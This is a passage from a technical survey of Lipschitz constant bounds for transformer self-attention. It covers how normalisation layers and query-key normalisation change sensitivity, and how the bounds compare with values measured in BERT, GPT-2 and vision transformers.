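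The lower bound is still far below the upper bound. For the width-768 head, the lower bound is 9.95 if $A$ has the eigenvalue $-1/8$, while the upper bound is 1,066. In the construction with tokens at $Ru$ and $-Ru$, the attention rows are almost one-hot, so the value path is near its maximum while the score path has vanished. The construction therefore confirms the factor $\sqrt n$ in the upper bound, but not the factor $R^2\|A\|_2$ that multiplies it.

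A different sequence produces both factors. Suppose that on some plane $W_V$ is the identity and

$$A=\frac18\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Put 98 tokens at $(R,0)$, one at $(0,R)$ and one at $(0,-R)$. Each of the 98 has score $-96$ with itself and its copies, and score 0 with each of the other two. It splits its weight evenly between those two, which lie at opposite ends of the ball. Now move the token at $(0,R)$ a small distance $t$ to the left and the token at $(0,-R)$ the same distance to the right. In each of the 98 rows, one score rises by $Rt/8$ and the other falls by $Rt/8$, which moves the output by $R^2t/8=96t$. The input has moved by $\sqrt2\,t$ in the Frobenius norm, and the ratio is

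$$\frac{96\sqrt{98}}{\sqrt2}=672.$$

For these weights, the Lipschitz constant lies between 672 and 1,066. With $n-2$ tokens at $(R,0)$, the ratio is $96\sqrt{(n-2)/2}$, so the contribution of the score path itself grows like $\sqrt n$.

| Quantity for the width-768 head | $n=100$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, unmasked theorem as stated | 3,330 | 33,256 |
| Castin and colleagues, with $n+1$ | 1,671 | 16,629 |
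| Derived bound | 1,066 | 9,796 |
| Ratio reached by the sequence above | 672 | 6,788 |

These are worst cases. On ordinary text, Castin and colleagues measured slower growth in BERT, close to $n^{1/4}$.

### A limit for very long sequences

The Frobenius bound goes to infinity with $n$, but the Lipschitz constant does not. Castin and colleagues state a second bound, based on earlier computations by Geshkovski and colleagues, that holds for every length:

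$$\|W_V\|_2\,\big(1+3\|A\|_2R^2\big)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2}.$$

To reach it, they treat a sequence as a distribution of mass, with mass $1/n$ at each token. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the mass must travel to turn one into the other. For a small perturbation of a sequence, this distance equals the perturbation's Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt n$. The output change is also divided by $\sqrt n$, so the ratio of output movement to input movement is unchanged. A Lipschitz constant in the Wasserstein distance therefore also bounds the Frobenius constant at every $n$.

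For the width-768 head, the formula gives about $7\times10^{85}$. It improves on the theorem with $4n+1$ only for sequences of more than $10^{166}$ tokens.

A short argument explains both the limit and its size. Write $\beta=R^2\|A\|_2$, the largest size that any score can have. Two scores in a row differ by at most $2\beta$, so softmax can favour one token over another by a factor of at most $e^{2\beta}$, and no token can hold more than $e^{2\beta}/n$ of the weight in a row. Over all $n$ rows, a token receives at most $e^{2\beta}$, whatever $n$ is. Using this as the value of $c$ in the derived bound gives

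$$\|W_V\|_2\Big(e^{\beta}+(e^{\beta}+1)\,\beta\Big).$$

This bound has half the exponent of the published one, and its value for the width-768 head falls to about $5\times10^{43}$. But it helps only when $e^{2\beta}$ is below $n$. At $\beta=96$, $n$ would have to exceed $10^{83}$ tokens, more than the usual estimate of $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe.

The length-free bound is useful for heads with small scores, because its exponential is then small. With $\beta=1$, it gives 6.4 at any length, while the ordinary derived bound gives 21 at $n=100$ and is the larger of the two from eight tokens on.

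For large scores, no proof can remove the exponential. Return to one token at $Ru$ and $n-1$ tokens at $-Ru$, and let $n-1$ equal $e^{2\gamma R^2}$. The sheer number of identical tokens now exactly offsets the higher score of the lone one, which gets half the weight in each of their rows. Both paths are active there. If the lone token moves by 1 along $u$, each of the other outputs moves by $(1+\gamma R^2)/2$, and together they move by

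$$\tfrac12\,(1+\gamma R^2)\,e^{\gamma R^2}.$$

Castin and colleagues prove that the leading part of this expression is a lower bound for large $R$. If $A$ has an eigenvalue equal to $-\|A\|_2$, then $\gamma R^2=\beta$, and the expression is within a factor of about 2 of the bound with exponent $\beta$. For a general symmetric $A$, their upper and lower exponents can differ by up to a factor of 16, because a positive eigenvalue counts for only an eighth of its size.

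Dividing a layer's output by its Lipschitz bound makes the layer's constant at most 1, but dividing by the length-free bound of $10^{85}$ would shrink the output to almost zero. Castin and colleagues warn that using this bound would greatly reduce expressive power on shorter sequences. They consider dividing by the $\sqrt n$ bound promising when the length is fixed, as in image models. For the width-768 head, dividing by even the derived bound would shrink the output by a factor of 1,066.

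A finite constant can be useful in theoretical work, however large it is. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* proves that a prompt of any length can convey only a limited amount of new information to a fixed transformer. Its proof treats the sequence as a distribution in the same way, so one argument covers all prompt lengths.

Related results have the same exponential dependence. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) compares attention over $n$ tokens sampled from a distribution with attention over the whole distribution. If all tokens and queries have norm at most $R$, its bound on the difference is proportional to $e^{2\beta}/\sqrt n$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, but at $\beta=96$ it is too large to be useful at any realistic length. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* uses a Wasserstein distance that averages the distances travelled without squaring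 them, and that can also compare sequences of different lengths. Its bound depends explicitly on length only through $\sqrt{\ln n}$. For dot-product attention, however, the bound also depends on the size of the exponentiated scores, which is exponential in $R^2$.

For masked attention, Castin and colleagues state the same formula, which does not depend on length, using a distance that does not allow mass to move between positions. The formula fails when the scores are close to zero. With $A=0$, the identity as $W_V$ and two tokens, it gives exactly 1. The first output is $x_1$ and the second is the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Moving $x_1$ by 1 therefore moves the outputs by 1 and $1/2$, and the Frobenius norm of this change is about 1.12, which exceeds 1.

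Masked attention has a bound that does not depend on the number of tokens $n$, but its constant is larger. In row $i$, each token gets at most $e^{2\beta}/i$ of the weight, so the value path moves output $i$ by at most $e^{2\beta}$ times the average movement of the first $i$ tokens. Hardy's inequality states that replacing a list of non-negative numbers with its running averages at most doubles its Euclidean length. The value path therefore contributes at most $2e^{2\beta}\|W_V\|_2$ for every $n$. By the same argument, moving the keys contributes at most $4\beta e^{2\beta}\|W_V\|_2$. Moving the queries adds at most $\beta\|W_V\|_2$.

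### Measuring the token that moves most

In the largest-token norm, the exponential and the factor $\sqrt n$ both disappear. If no token moves by more than 1, the value path moves each output by $W_V$ times a weighted average of the token movements, and that average also has length at most 1. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* uses the same property to show that averaging cannot lengthen the longest token.

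For the score path, each score changes by at most $R\|A\|_2$ because the query moves and by at most $R\|A\|_2$ because the key moves. Before multiplication by $W_V$, the output moves by the covariance between these score changes and the tokens. The score changes have standard deviation at most $2R\|A\|_2$ and the tokens have standard deviation at most $R$ in any direction, so the covariance is at most $2R^2\|A\|_2$. Together,

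$$\mathrm{Lip}_{\max}(f)\le\|W_V\|_2\,\big(1+2R^2\|A\|_2\big).$$

For the width-768 head this is 193, whether the sequence has 100 tokens or a million.

Emadi obtained the corresponding bound for a layer with $H$ heads and temperature $\tau$. At an input whose longest token has norm $R$, the local Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\|W_O\|_2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|W_V^{(h)}\|_2\left(1+\frac{\tilde\theta_h}{\tau}\,\frac{2R^2\,\|W_Q^{(h)}\|_2\|W_K^{(h)}\|_2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

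Here $\theta$ measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly a row's attention weight can be divided between two groups of tokens, and $\tilde\theta_h$ is its largest value in any row of head $h$. Emadi's proof multiplies the largest score change by $\theta/\tau$ to bound the total change in the attention weights, then multiplies by the length of the longest value vector. With one head, $\tau=1$, $\theta=1$ and no output matrix, the result is the bound derived above, except that the product of the query and key matrices' norms replaces the norm of the matrices' product.

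Keeping $\theta$ in the bound can tighten it at a particular input. If every row of the width-768 head gave 90% of its weight to one token, $\theta$ would be 0.36 and the bound would fall from 193 to 70. A single row that divides its weight evenly would bring the bound back to 193, because $\tilde\theta_h$ is a maximum over rows. For a bound over a set of inputs, Emadi sets $\theta$ to 1, since the attention weights can change along the path from one input to another.

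As with the Frobenius bounds, the square-root rule for joined heads is tighter than the sum when the heads have equal bounds. For twelve heads with a bound of 193 each and an output matrix of norm 1, the square-root rule gives 669, compared with 2,316 for the sum.

The bound of 193 for one head is almost tight. In the earlier sequence of 100 tokens, if the two tokens at $(0,R)$ and $(0,-R)$ move as before and each of the 98 tokens at $(R,0)$ also moves a distance $t$ along the second axis, the change in the queries doubles every score change. Each of the 98 outputs then moves by $192t$, although no token moves further than $t$. Therefore no bound that uses only $\|W_V\|_2$, $\|A\|_2$ and $R$ can be much lower.

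The bound does not depend on $n$, but it does depend on the layer width $d$. If the entries of each token have a root-mean-square size of 1, then $R^2=d$, and the score path contributes $2d/\sqrt{d_k}$ (the source of the 192) before the weight norms are included.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues measured a sequence by its largest row before these sensitivity bounds appeared. They did so in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) to study how well attention generalises from a limited number of examples. They counted how many functions are needed to approximate every head with bounded weights on $m$ sequences of length $T$. The logarithm of that number depends on $T$ only through $\log(mT)$. They considered changes to the weights rather than to the input, but averaging over tokens again adds no factor of $\sqrt T$.

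### Choosing and converting norms

Multiplying a Lipschitz constant in one norm by $\sqrt n$ gives a valid bound in the other, but the result can be much looser than the best available. For the width-768 head at $n=100$, the largest-token bound of 193 converts to a Frobenius bound of 1,930, the same bound that Proposition 1 of Yudin and colleagues gives, while a direct proof gives 1,066. Converting the other way loses more. The Frobenius bound of 1,066 becomes a largest-token bound of 10,660, while a direct proof gives 193. Emadi therefore presents his length-free results as statements about the worst-affected token, not about totals over the sequence.

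The better choice depends on how the perturbation is spread. The table compares two perturbations of 100 tokens that both have Frobenius norm 0.1.

| Perturbation | Limit on any one output, from 193 | Limit on the Frobenius total, from 193 | Limit on the Frobenius total, from 1,066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token moves by 0.1 | 19.3 | 193 | 107 |
| All 100 tokens move by 0.01 | 1.93 | 19.3 | 107 |

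If one token is altered, the Frobenius bound limits the total change in the outputs more tightly. For noise on all tokens, the largest-token bound is tighter by a factor of more than 5, because the Frobenius bound also covers the case where all the movement falls on one influential token. If only the worst single output matters, the largest-token bound is tighter in both cases.

The limit is tighter when only one token moves. The change then affects another token's output through a single key and value. If $\|W_V\|_2=1$ and the altered token has weight $p$ in that output's attention row, the output moves by at most $p+2p(1-p)R^2\|A\|_2$ times the token's movement. For the width-768 head, this multiplier never exceeds 48.5, about a quarter of 193.

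All these limits are useful only for small perturbations. Each output is an average of values of length at most $R\|W_V\|_2$, so it cannot move by more than $2R\|W_V\|_2$, which is 55 in the example. The bound of 193 gives a smaller limit only while every token moves by less than 0.29, or about 1% of $R$. Replacing a word usually moves its token much further than that.

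## What do normalisation layers change?

In most transformers, a normalisation layer sets the token radius $R$ that all these bounds depend on. It rescales each token to a standard size before the attention layer, so attention acts on a bounded set. Normalisation and attention together therefore have a Lipschitz constant over all inputs, which attention alone lacks. But that constant is very large, because the normalisation layer is highly sensitive to changes in tokens near zero.

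### The size of a normalised token

RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, divides a token by the root-mean-square size of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{s(x)},\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}+\epsilon}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation and adds a learned bias $b$:

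$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)}+b,$$

where $\sigma(x)^2$ is the variance of the entries plus $\epsilon$.

The vector $x/s(x)$ is never longer than $\sqrt d$, so the token radius after RMSNorm is at most $\sqrt d\,\max_j|\gamma_j|$ for any input. LayerNorm's bias $b$ adds at most $\|b\|$. With unit gain and $d=768$, the RMSNorm bound gives $R^2=768$, the value in the running example. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) places the outputs on an ellipsoid that depends only on trained parameters. They lie exactly on it when $\epsilon=0$ and slightly inside it when $\epsilon$ is positive.

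The gain can move into the attention weights. Write $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix with entries $\gamma_j$. Attention after RMSNorm is the same function as attention after RMSNorm with unit gain, provided we replace $A$ by $\Gamma A\Gamma$ and $W_V$ by $\Gamma W_V$. The derived Frobenius bound on the attention step becomes

$$\|\Gamma W_V\|_2\Big(\sqrt n+(\sqrt n+1)\,d\,\|\Gamma A\Gamma\|_2\Big).$$

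Castin and colleagues absorb the factor $\sqrt d$ as well, which puts the tokens on the unit sphere and leaves $R=1$.

A limit on the norms of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore does not limit the layer's sensitivity unless it also covers the gain. Doubling every gain in the width-768 example with 100 tokens multiplies the effective score matrix by 4 and the effective value matrix by 2, which raises the bound from 1,066 to 8,468. Absorbing the gain into the weights can also tighten a bound. If one coordinate has gain 10 but the three weight matrices ignore it, the effective norms stay the same and the bound remains 1,066, whereas using the largest gain to set $R$ would give a bound of 105,610.

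The LayerNorm bias affects attention's sensitivity only through the queries, since a key bias doesn't change the attention weights and a value bias shifts every output by a constant.

### The sensitivity of the normalisation itself

Differentiating RMSNorm gives

$$J(x)=\frac{1}{s(x)}\,\Gamma\left(I-\frac{xx^T}{d\,s(x)^2}\right).$$

With unit gain, a small change perpendicular to the token grows by a factor of $1/s(x)$. A change along the token's own direction grows by only $\epsilon/s(x)^3$, as Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*. The local Lipschitz constant is thus at most the largest gain divided by $s(x)$. The smallest possible value of $s(x)$ is $\sqrt\epsilon$, at the zero token, where the Jacobian is exactly $\Gamma/\sqrt\epsilon$. The Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm over all inputs is therefore

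$$\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\sqrt\epsilon},$$

which is 316 for unit gain and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$. Emadi proves the same expression as an upper bound for LayerNorm, with the local value $\max_j|\gamma_j|/\sigma(x)$. LayerNorm also ignores any change that adds the same amount to every entry.

| Root-mean-square size of the token | Amplification across the token's direction | Amplification along it |
|---|---|---|
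| 0 | 316 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.00000001 |

If $\epsilon=0$, the normalisation layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. For a unit vector $u$ and $t>0$, the tokens $tu$ and $-tu$ are $2t$ apart, but with unit gain their normalised versions are $2\sqrt d$ apart however small $t$ is.

Published constants differ for reasons that have little to do with the layer. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives an RMSNorm constant that is $\sqrt d$ times larger because its formula adds $\epsilon$ to the squared length instead of the mean square. Kim and colleagues derived a LayerNorm bound in the norm that measures a token by its largest entry, and described it as loose. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, 2023) states such a bound as $d\max_j|\gamma_j|/\sqrt\epsilon$,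 which is about 243,000 at width 768. Converting Emadi's Euclidean bound to that norm multiplies it by at most $\sqrt d$ and gives 8,764.

### Small tokens are the sensitive ones

Let $g(X)=f(\mathrm{norm}(X))$ be attention applied to normalised tokens, and ignore $\epsilon$. Multiplying all tokens by $c>0$ leaves the normalised tokens unchanged, so $g(cX)=g(X)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $X$ gives

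$$J_g(cX)=\frac1c\,J_g(X).$$

Making the tokens ten times longer ($c = 10$) divides the sensitivity by 10. Without softmax or normalisation, the sensitivity of attention instead grows like $R^2$ along a ray. Zhang and Sennrich found the same factor $1/c$ in one part of the gradient that reaches the weights.

The argument also applies to each token separately, since normalisation acts on one token at a time. A token with a small norm therefore remains sensitive to perturbations even if the other tokens in the sequence have large norms. In the width-768 example with unit gain, the local constant is at most 1,066 if every token has root-mean-square size 1 and at most 107 if every token has size 10. Over all inputs, the composition rule gives a bound of $1{,}066\times316$, or about 337,000.

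The two worst cases multiplied by the composition rule can partly coincide. Consider the earlier input, with one token at zero and the others split almost evenly between two opposite directions. RMSNorm amplifies a movement of the zero token by a factor of 316, and attention amplifies the resulting movement by a factor of 95. If the other tokens are long enough to reach almost the full radius after normalisation, the output moves about 30,000 times as far as the input. The Lipschitz constant of the normalised head with these weights lies between 30,000 and 337,000.

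Tokens with large norms are stable only against perturbations of a fixed absolute size. If every token moves by 1% of its own norm, $g$ changes by the same amount regardless of the tokens' scale.

### Before or after the residual sum

A transformer adds the output of attention to the tokens that entered the layer. The original design normalises after this sum (post-normalisation), but most later models normalise the input of attention and leave the sum alone (pre-normalisation). The two layers and their Jacobians are

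$$X+f(\mathrm{norm}(X)):\quad I+J_f(\mathrm{norm}(X))\,J_{\mathrm{norm}}(X),$$

$$\mathrm{norm}(X+f(X)):\quad J_{\mathrm{norm}}(X+f(X))\,\big(I+J_f(X)\big).$$

With pre-normalisation, each token's running sum can grow from layer to layer. As it grows, the attention term in the Jacobian shrinks and the layer approaches the identity. With post-normalisation, the previous layer fixes the size of the tokens that attention receives, and the normalisation acts on the sum of each token and its attention output. The layer is then sensitive to perturbations where the two nearly cancel.

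The worst-case bounds are nearly the same for both placements. With unit gain and the largest-token bound of 193 for the width-768 head, Emadi's formulas give 61,033 for the attention step with pre-normalisation and 61,348 with post-normalisation. However, when Emadi trained three 774-million-parameter models with each placement for 2,000 updates, those with pre-normalisation reached an average loss of 4.51, while two of the three with post-normalisation stalled near 7.67. Emadi does not attribute this gap to the per-layer bounds.

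Another placement of the normalisation layers removes the fixed radius. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports, the open language model OLMo 2 normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward step before adding it to the sum. Attention therefore takes the unnormalised sum as input. Each step can lengthen a token by at most $\sqrt d\,\max_j|\gamma_j|$ (plus $\|b\|$ with a bias), so the radius stays finite but its limit grows with depth. After 20 steps with unit gain, the limit is at least 20 times the one after a single RMSNorm, and the largest possible score is 400 times higher. OLMo 2 instead limits the scores by normalising the queries and keys.

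### Normalising queries and keys

Query-key normalisation comes from Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*. They divide every query and key by its length and multiply their dot product by a learned scale $g$, so the score becomes

$$g\,\frac{q_i^Tk_j}{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|}.$$

The fraction is a cosine, so it lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the score lies between $-g$ and $g$. The scale $g$ is necessary because cosines alone are too close together for softmax to single out a token. With $g=1$ and 100 tokens, the largest possible weight is about 7%. Henry and colleagues start $g$ at $\log_2(L^2-L)$, where $L$ is the 97.5th percentile of sequence lengths in the training data. For $L=75$, the starting value is 12.4.

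Query-key normalisation was designed to improve translation from little data. The average BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose by 0.928 across five language pairs. The compared systems also differed in another normalisation layer, so query-key normalisation may not account for the whole gain.

The method spread because it stabilised large models. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) saw the training loss diverge after a few thousand steps in models of around 8 billion parameters. Extremely large scores had made the attention rows almost one-hot. They prevented the divergence by applying LayerNorm to queries and keys, an approach they credit to Gilmer and colleagues. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the problem in smaller models and found that query-key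 normalisation allowed a 1.2-billion-parameter model to train at a learning rate of 0.3.

It is now common in open language models. Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples, and *The novelty exposed* quotes the Qwen3 report's reason for adding it, "to ensure stable training". *IMU-1* (2026) uses it in a small language model designed to learn from less data.

These models use RMSNorm with learned gains $\gamma_q$ and $\gamma_k$. If each head has its own normalisation and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ remains, the limit on the scores is

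$$g=\sqrt{d_k}\,\max_j|\gamma_{q,j}\,\gamma_{k,j}|.$$

For $d_k=64$ and unit gains, $g$ is 8, compared with 96 for the width-768 head without query-key normalisation. Small differences in the formula change this limit:

- *SwiftQK* (2026) reports that several recent open model series normalise the queries of all heads together. One head can then take up the whole length, and with 12 heads the limit returns to 96.
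- The formula in *IMU-1* omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so its starting gain of 1 allows scores up to 64 when $d_k=64$.
- *QUEST* (2026) normalises only the keys, which leaves the scores free to grow with the length of the query.

In every version the gain is a trained parameter, so the architecture alone sets no fixed limit.

### Bounded scores do not bound the sensitivity

A query $q_i$ changes direction by at most $\|W_Q\|_2\|\delta_i\|/\|q_i\|$ when its token moves by a small vector $\delta_i$, and each score in its row changes by at most $g$ times that amount. Keys behave in the same way. Repeating the largest-token derivation with these score changes gives, for an input whose shortest query has length $q_{\min}$ and shortest key has length $k_{\min}$, a local Lipschitz constant of at most

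$$\|W_V\|_2\left(1+g\,R\left(\frac{\|W_Q\|_2}{q_{\min}}+\frac{\|W_K\|_2}{k_{\min}}\right)\right).$$

The learned scale multiplies the whole score path. Doubling $W_Q$ leaves the bound unchanged, because it also doubles the query norm that normalisation divides by. A penalty on $\|W_Q\|_2$ alone therefore cannot lower this bound.

With $g=8$, $R^2=768$ and weight norms of 1, the bound is 56 if every query and key has length 8, compared with 193 without query-key normalisation. It rises to 5,544 if the shortest query and key have length 0.08. A positive $\epsilon$ limits this growth, and with $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ the bound is at most about 17,500 for any lengths.

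A token of ordinary size can have a query of zero if it lies in directions that do not affect the query, so normalising the tokens beforehand does not keep queries away from zero. Suppose one token has a zero query, and the rest split evenly between two opposite points at distance $R$ from the origin, with opposite keys. A small movement of the first token can then move its output about $R/\sqrt\epsilon$ times as far, a factor of 8,764 here. For ordinary attention on the same bounded set, this factor never exceeds 193. Query-key normalisation therefore makes the worst-case sensitivity at least 45 times higher in this example, even though it lowers the largest possible score from 96 to 8.

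The values also remain unbounded. The factor $R/\sqrt\epsilon$ grows with $R$, so query-key normalisation alone does not give self-attention a Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *DNT* (2025) concludes that query-key normalisation cannot fully replace normalisation before attention during training, because token size still affects the gradient of $W_V$. The cosine attention in LipsFormer, a vision transformer, has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* controls the weights instead of relying on normalisation layers.

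Query-key normalisation also discards the information in the lengths of queries and keys. Tao and colleagues note that a long query sharpens its row of attention weights and a long key changes how strongly its token attracts attention. In language models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between sequences but kept the directions. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention but by only 0.00012 with query-key normalisation, so the standard model had been using the key lengths.

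Their alternative, QK-MAP, computes the queries and keys from the sines and cosines of a learned linear map $xW_p$. The vector of these features has a fixed norm, and differentiating it shows that it changes by at most $\|W_p\|_2$ times the change in the token. In its direct form, the method therefore bounds both the queries and their derivatives without a factor of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$. The values still depend linearly on the tokens.

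Tao and colleagues also replaced random words in a text sample with "AAA" and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. With 5% of the words replaced, perplexity rose from 122.8 to 191.7 (56%) for standard attention, from 111.8 to 177.7 (59%) with query-key normalisation and from 95.6 to 153.3 (60%) with QK-MAP. Both alternatives predicted the damaged text better than standard attention did because they predicted better overall, even though the replacements raised their perplexity by a slightly larger percentage.

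## How close are the bounds to the sensitivity measured in trained models?

On ordinary text, the measured sensitivity of attention layers grows with sequence length roughly like $n^{1/4}$, more slowly than the $\sqrt n$ in the Frobenius bounds. Constructed sequences reach $\sqrt n$ in some of the same layers, so the slower growth comes from the inputs, not from a loose dependence on $n$ in the proofs. The bounds are less accurate in size, and some published formulas exceed the true value by a factor of hundreds or more even at a single known input.

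### Measuring the local constant

The local Lipschitz constant of a layer at an input $X$ is the spectral norm of its Jacobian $J$. For 100 tokens of width 768, $J$ has 76,800 rows and as many columns. That makes about 5.9 billion entries, which would take up 24 gigabytes in single precision. The power method finds the norm without building the matrix. It needs only two operations, and standard automatic differentiation software provides both:

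- A Jacobian-vector product $JU$ gives the first-order change in the output when the input moves in the direction $U$.
- A vector-Jacobian product $J^TV$ carries a vector back from the output to the input, as backpropagation does with gradients.

The method starts from a random direction $U$ of Frobenius norm 1. Each round computes $V=JU$ and records the norm of $V$, then computes $J^TV$ and rescales it to norm 1 to get the next $U$. Before rescaling, a round therefore multiplies $U$ by $J^TJ$, which multiplies the component of $U$ along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The component with the largest singular value soon outgrows the others, and the recorded norm approaches $\|J\|_2$.

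In the earlier two-token example, suppose $U$ starts as the direction that lengthens the second token. The recorded norm is 1.10 at first, 1.140 after one round and 1.144 after two, approaching the true value of 1.15. Each recorded norm is the amplification of an actual perturbation, so stopping early can only underestimate the local constant.

Castin and colleagues used this method for their measurements. In their appendix, they track the product of $U$ with $J^TJU$, which converges to the square of the norm, but they call the limit the norm. Their main text has the correct relation. Their results suggest that they took the square root, because the values they report for their constructed inputs grow like $\sqrt n$, as the norm should, while its square should grow like $n$.

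### Two reasons for a gap

A value measured at data is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over the whole set of permitted inputs. If $m$ is the largest measured value, $K$ the true constant over the set and $B$ an upper bound, then $m\le K\le B$ and

$$\frac Bm=\frac BK\cdot\frac Km.$$

The ratio $B/K$ is the looseness of the bound. The ratio $K/m$ measures how far the tested inputs are from the worst ones.

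For one of the width-768 heads discussed earlier, the Lipschitz constant over sequences of 100 tokens lies between 672 and 1,066. When all 100 tokens are identical, the same head has a local constant of only 1. A researcher who measured only that input would conclude that the upper bound is 1,066 times too high. In fact, the bound is at most 1.6 times the true constant, and the remaining factor of at least 672 comes from the choice of input.

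Castin and colleagues tried to find the worst input by gradient ascent on the local Lipschitz constant, but got poor results, which they attribute to a highly non-convex landscape. They instead constructed inputs with a large local constant by hand.

A bound that applies at a single $X$ avoids the problem. If the measurement uses the same $X$, all of the difference between the bound and the measured sensitivity comes from the bound being loose.

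### Text in BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), two language models that each have 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and width 768. The texts came from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG News, a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they ran ten non-overlapping extracts through the model and recorded the tokens just before a chosen attention layer. They applied the power method to the whole layer, with all its heads.

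They also built inputs from an eigenvector of one head's score matrix, in which one token differs from $n-1$ identical ones, the same arrangement they used for their lower bound.

| Model and layer | Text | Growth on text | Growth on constructed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first layer | *Alice* | about $n^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| BERT with a causal mask, seventh layer | *Alice* | about $n^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt n$ |
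| GPT-2 with random weights, seventh layer | AG News | about $n^{1/4}$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Trained GPT-2, first and seventh layers | *Alice* | can exceed $\sqrt n$ | not reported |

From 2 to 100 tokens, $n^{1/4}$ grows by a factor of 2.7 and $\sqrt n$ by a factor of 7.1. The slower $n^{1/4}$ rate appears in GPT-2 even before training, so training alone cannot explain it.

The paper does not derive the exponent 1/4. For a single head, the value path contributes at most $\sqrt c\,\|W_V\|_2$, where $c$ is the largest total weight that any token receives. If the value path dominated the measurement, an exponent of 1/4 would require $c$ to grow at least like $\sqrt n$. The column sums of the attention weights would show whether it does.

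The constructed inputs are more realistic for BERT than for untrained GPT-2. For BERT, the scale $R$ was 15.5 in one layer and 21.5 in the other, close to the average length of token vectors on real text. For untrained GPT-2, $R$ was 100, while the average length on real text was 27.7. Smaller values of $R$ gave slower growth in untrained GPT-2. This fits the lower bound, which reaches $\sqrt n$ only if the scores are large enough for all the other tokens to attend strongly to the lone token. Raising $R$ from 27.7 to 100 makes every score 13 times larger, so the untrained GPT-2 result does not show that inputs of normal size can reach the worst-case rate.

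Even for BERT, an input that matches the average length may still be unreachable, because LayerNorm confines real tokens to an ellipsoid and the construction does not ensure that its tokens lie there. The constructed inputs show that the theorem's rate is right for a ball of radius $R$, but not that any text can produce such growth.

In trained GPT-2, sensitivity can grow faster than $\sqrt n$. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed, because the average norm of GPT-2's tokens changes with the length of the text. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the learned position vectors that GPT-2 adds to its tokens. Normalisation does not remove the effect, because unequal gains allow tokens in different directions to have different norms. The score path in the bound grows like $R^2$, so a 20% increase in token norm raises it by 44%, on top of any growth from $n$ itself.

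The published growth rates say little about the size of the gap. A rough calculation gives an idea of how high the bounds are. The quantity $R^2\gamma$ from the lower bound of Castin and colleagues, which is at least about 100 in the trained models, cannot exceed $R^2\|A\|_2$. At $R^2\gamma=100$, the derived bound for one head and 100 tokens is therefore at least

$$(10+11\times100)\,\|W_V\|_2=1{,}110\,\|W_V\|_2.$$

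The value path accounts for at most $10\,\|W_V\|_2$ of the bound, so whether the bound is close to the sensitivity on text depends almost entirely on whether the score path ever comes close to its limit.

### Image patches in vision transformers

Yudin and colleagues compared bounds with true norms for each attention head in ViT-L, a 2021 vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs of 196 tokens each. They found the bound in their Theorem 3 more accurate than the bounds of Hu and colleagues and of Castin and colleagues. They describe Hu and colleagues' bound as nowhere near tight.

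This ranking carries some information about the attention weights. Theorem 3 contains $\|X\|_2^2$, which reaches $196R^2$ if all the tokens point in nearly the same direction. When the score path dominates, it gives a smaller value than the bound of Castin and colleagues at 196 tokens only if

$$\frac{\|X\|_2^2}{R^2}\,\max_i\|J_i\|_2<24,$$

where $\|J_i\|_2$ is the sensitivity of the softmax in row $i$. With fully aligned tokens, every row would need a softmax sensitivity below 0.12, a quarter of the worst case. With tokens spread over many directions, the condition is easier to satisfy. So in heads where Theorem 3 wins, the tokens are spread out, the softmax is well below its worst case, or both.

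Yudin and colleagues extended the comparison to the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a 2025 model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. They used 100 images of about 1,500 tokens each. Their bound was again consistently lower than the other two. With fully aligned tokens, the softmax sensitivity would now have to stay below 0.045 in every row.

They did not compute the true norms for this model because that would take too much computation. The ranking is still meaningful, since the smaller of two valid upper bounds is always closer to the true norm, but how close is unknown. The plotted values are averages of logarithms over images, so comparing them gives the typical factor between two bounds but can hide a few images on which the order is reversed.

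### Softmax sensitivity during training

Emadi measured only $\theta$, the factor in the largest-token bound that reflects how evenly a row's attention weight can be split in two, and not the sensitivity of the whole layer. The measurements do not depend on an earlier claim about how sensitivity scales with depth, which the current version of the paper omits because reviewers found an error in the derivation.

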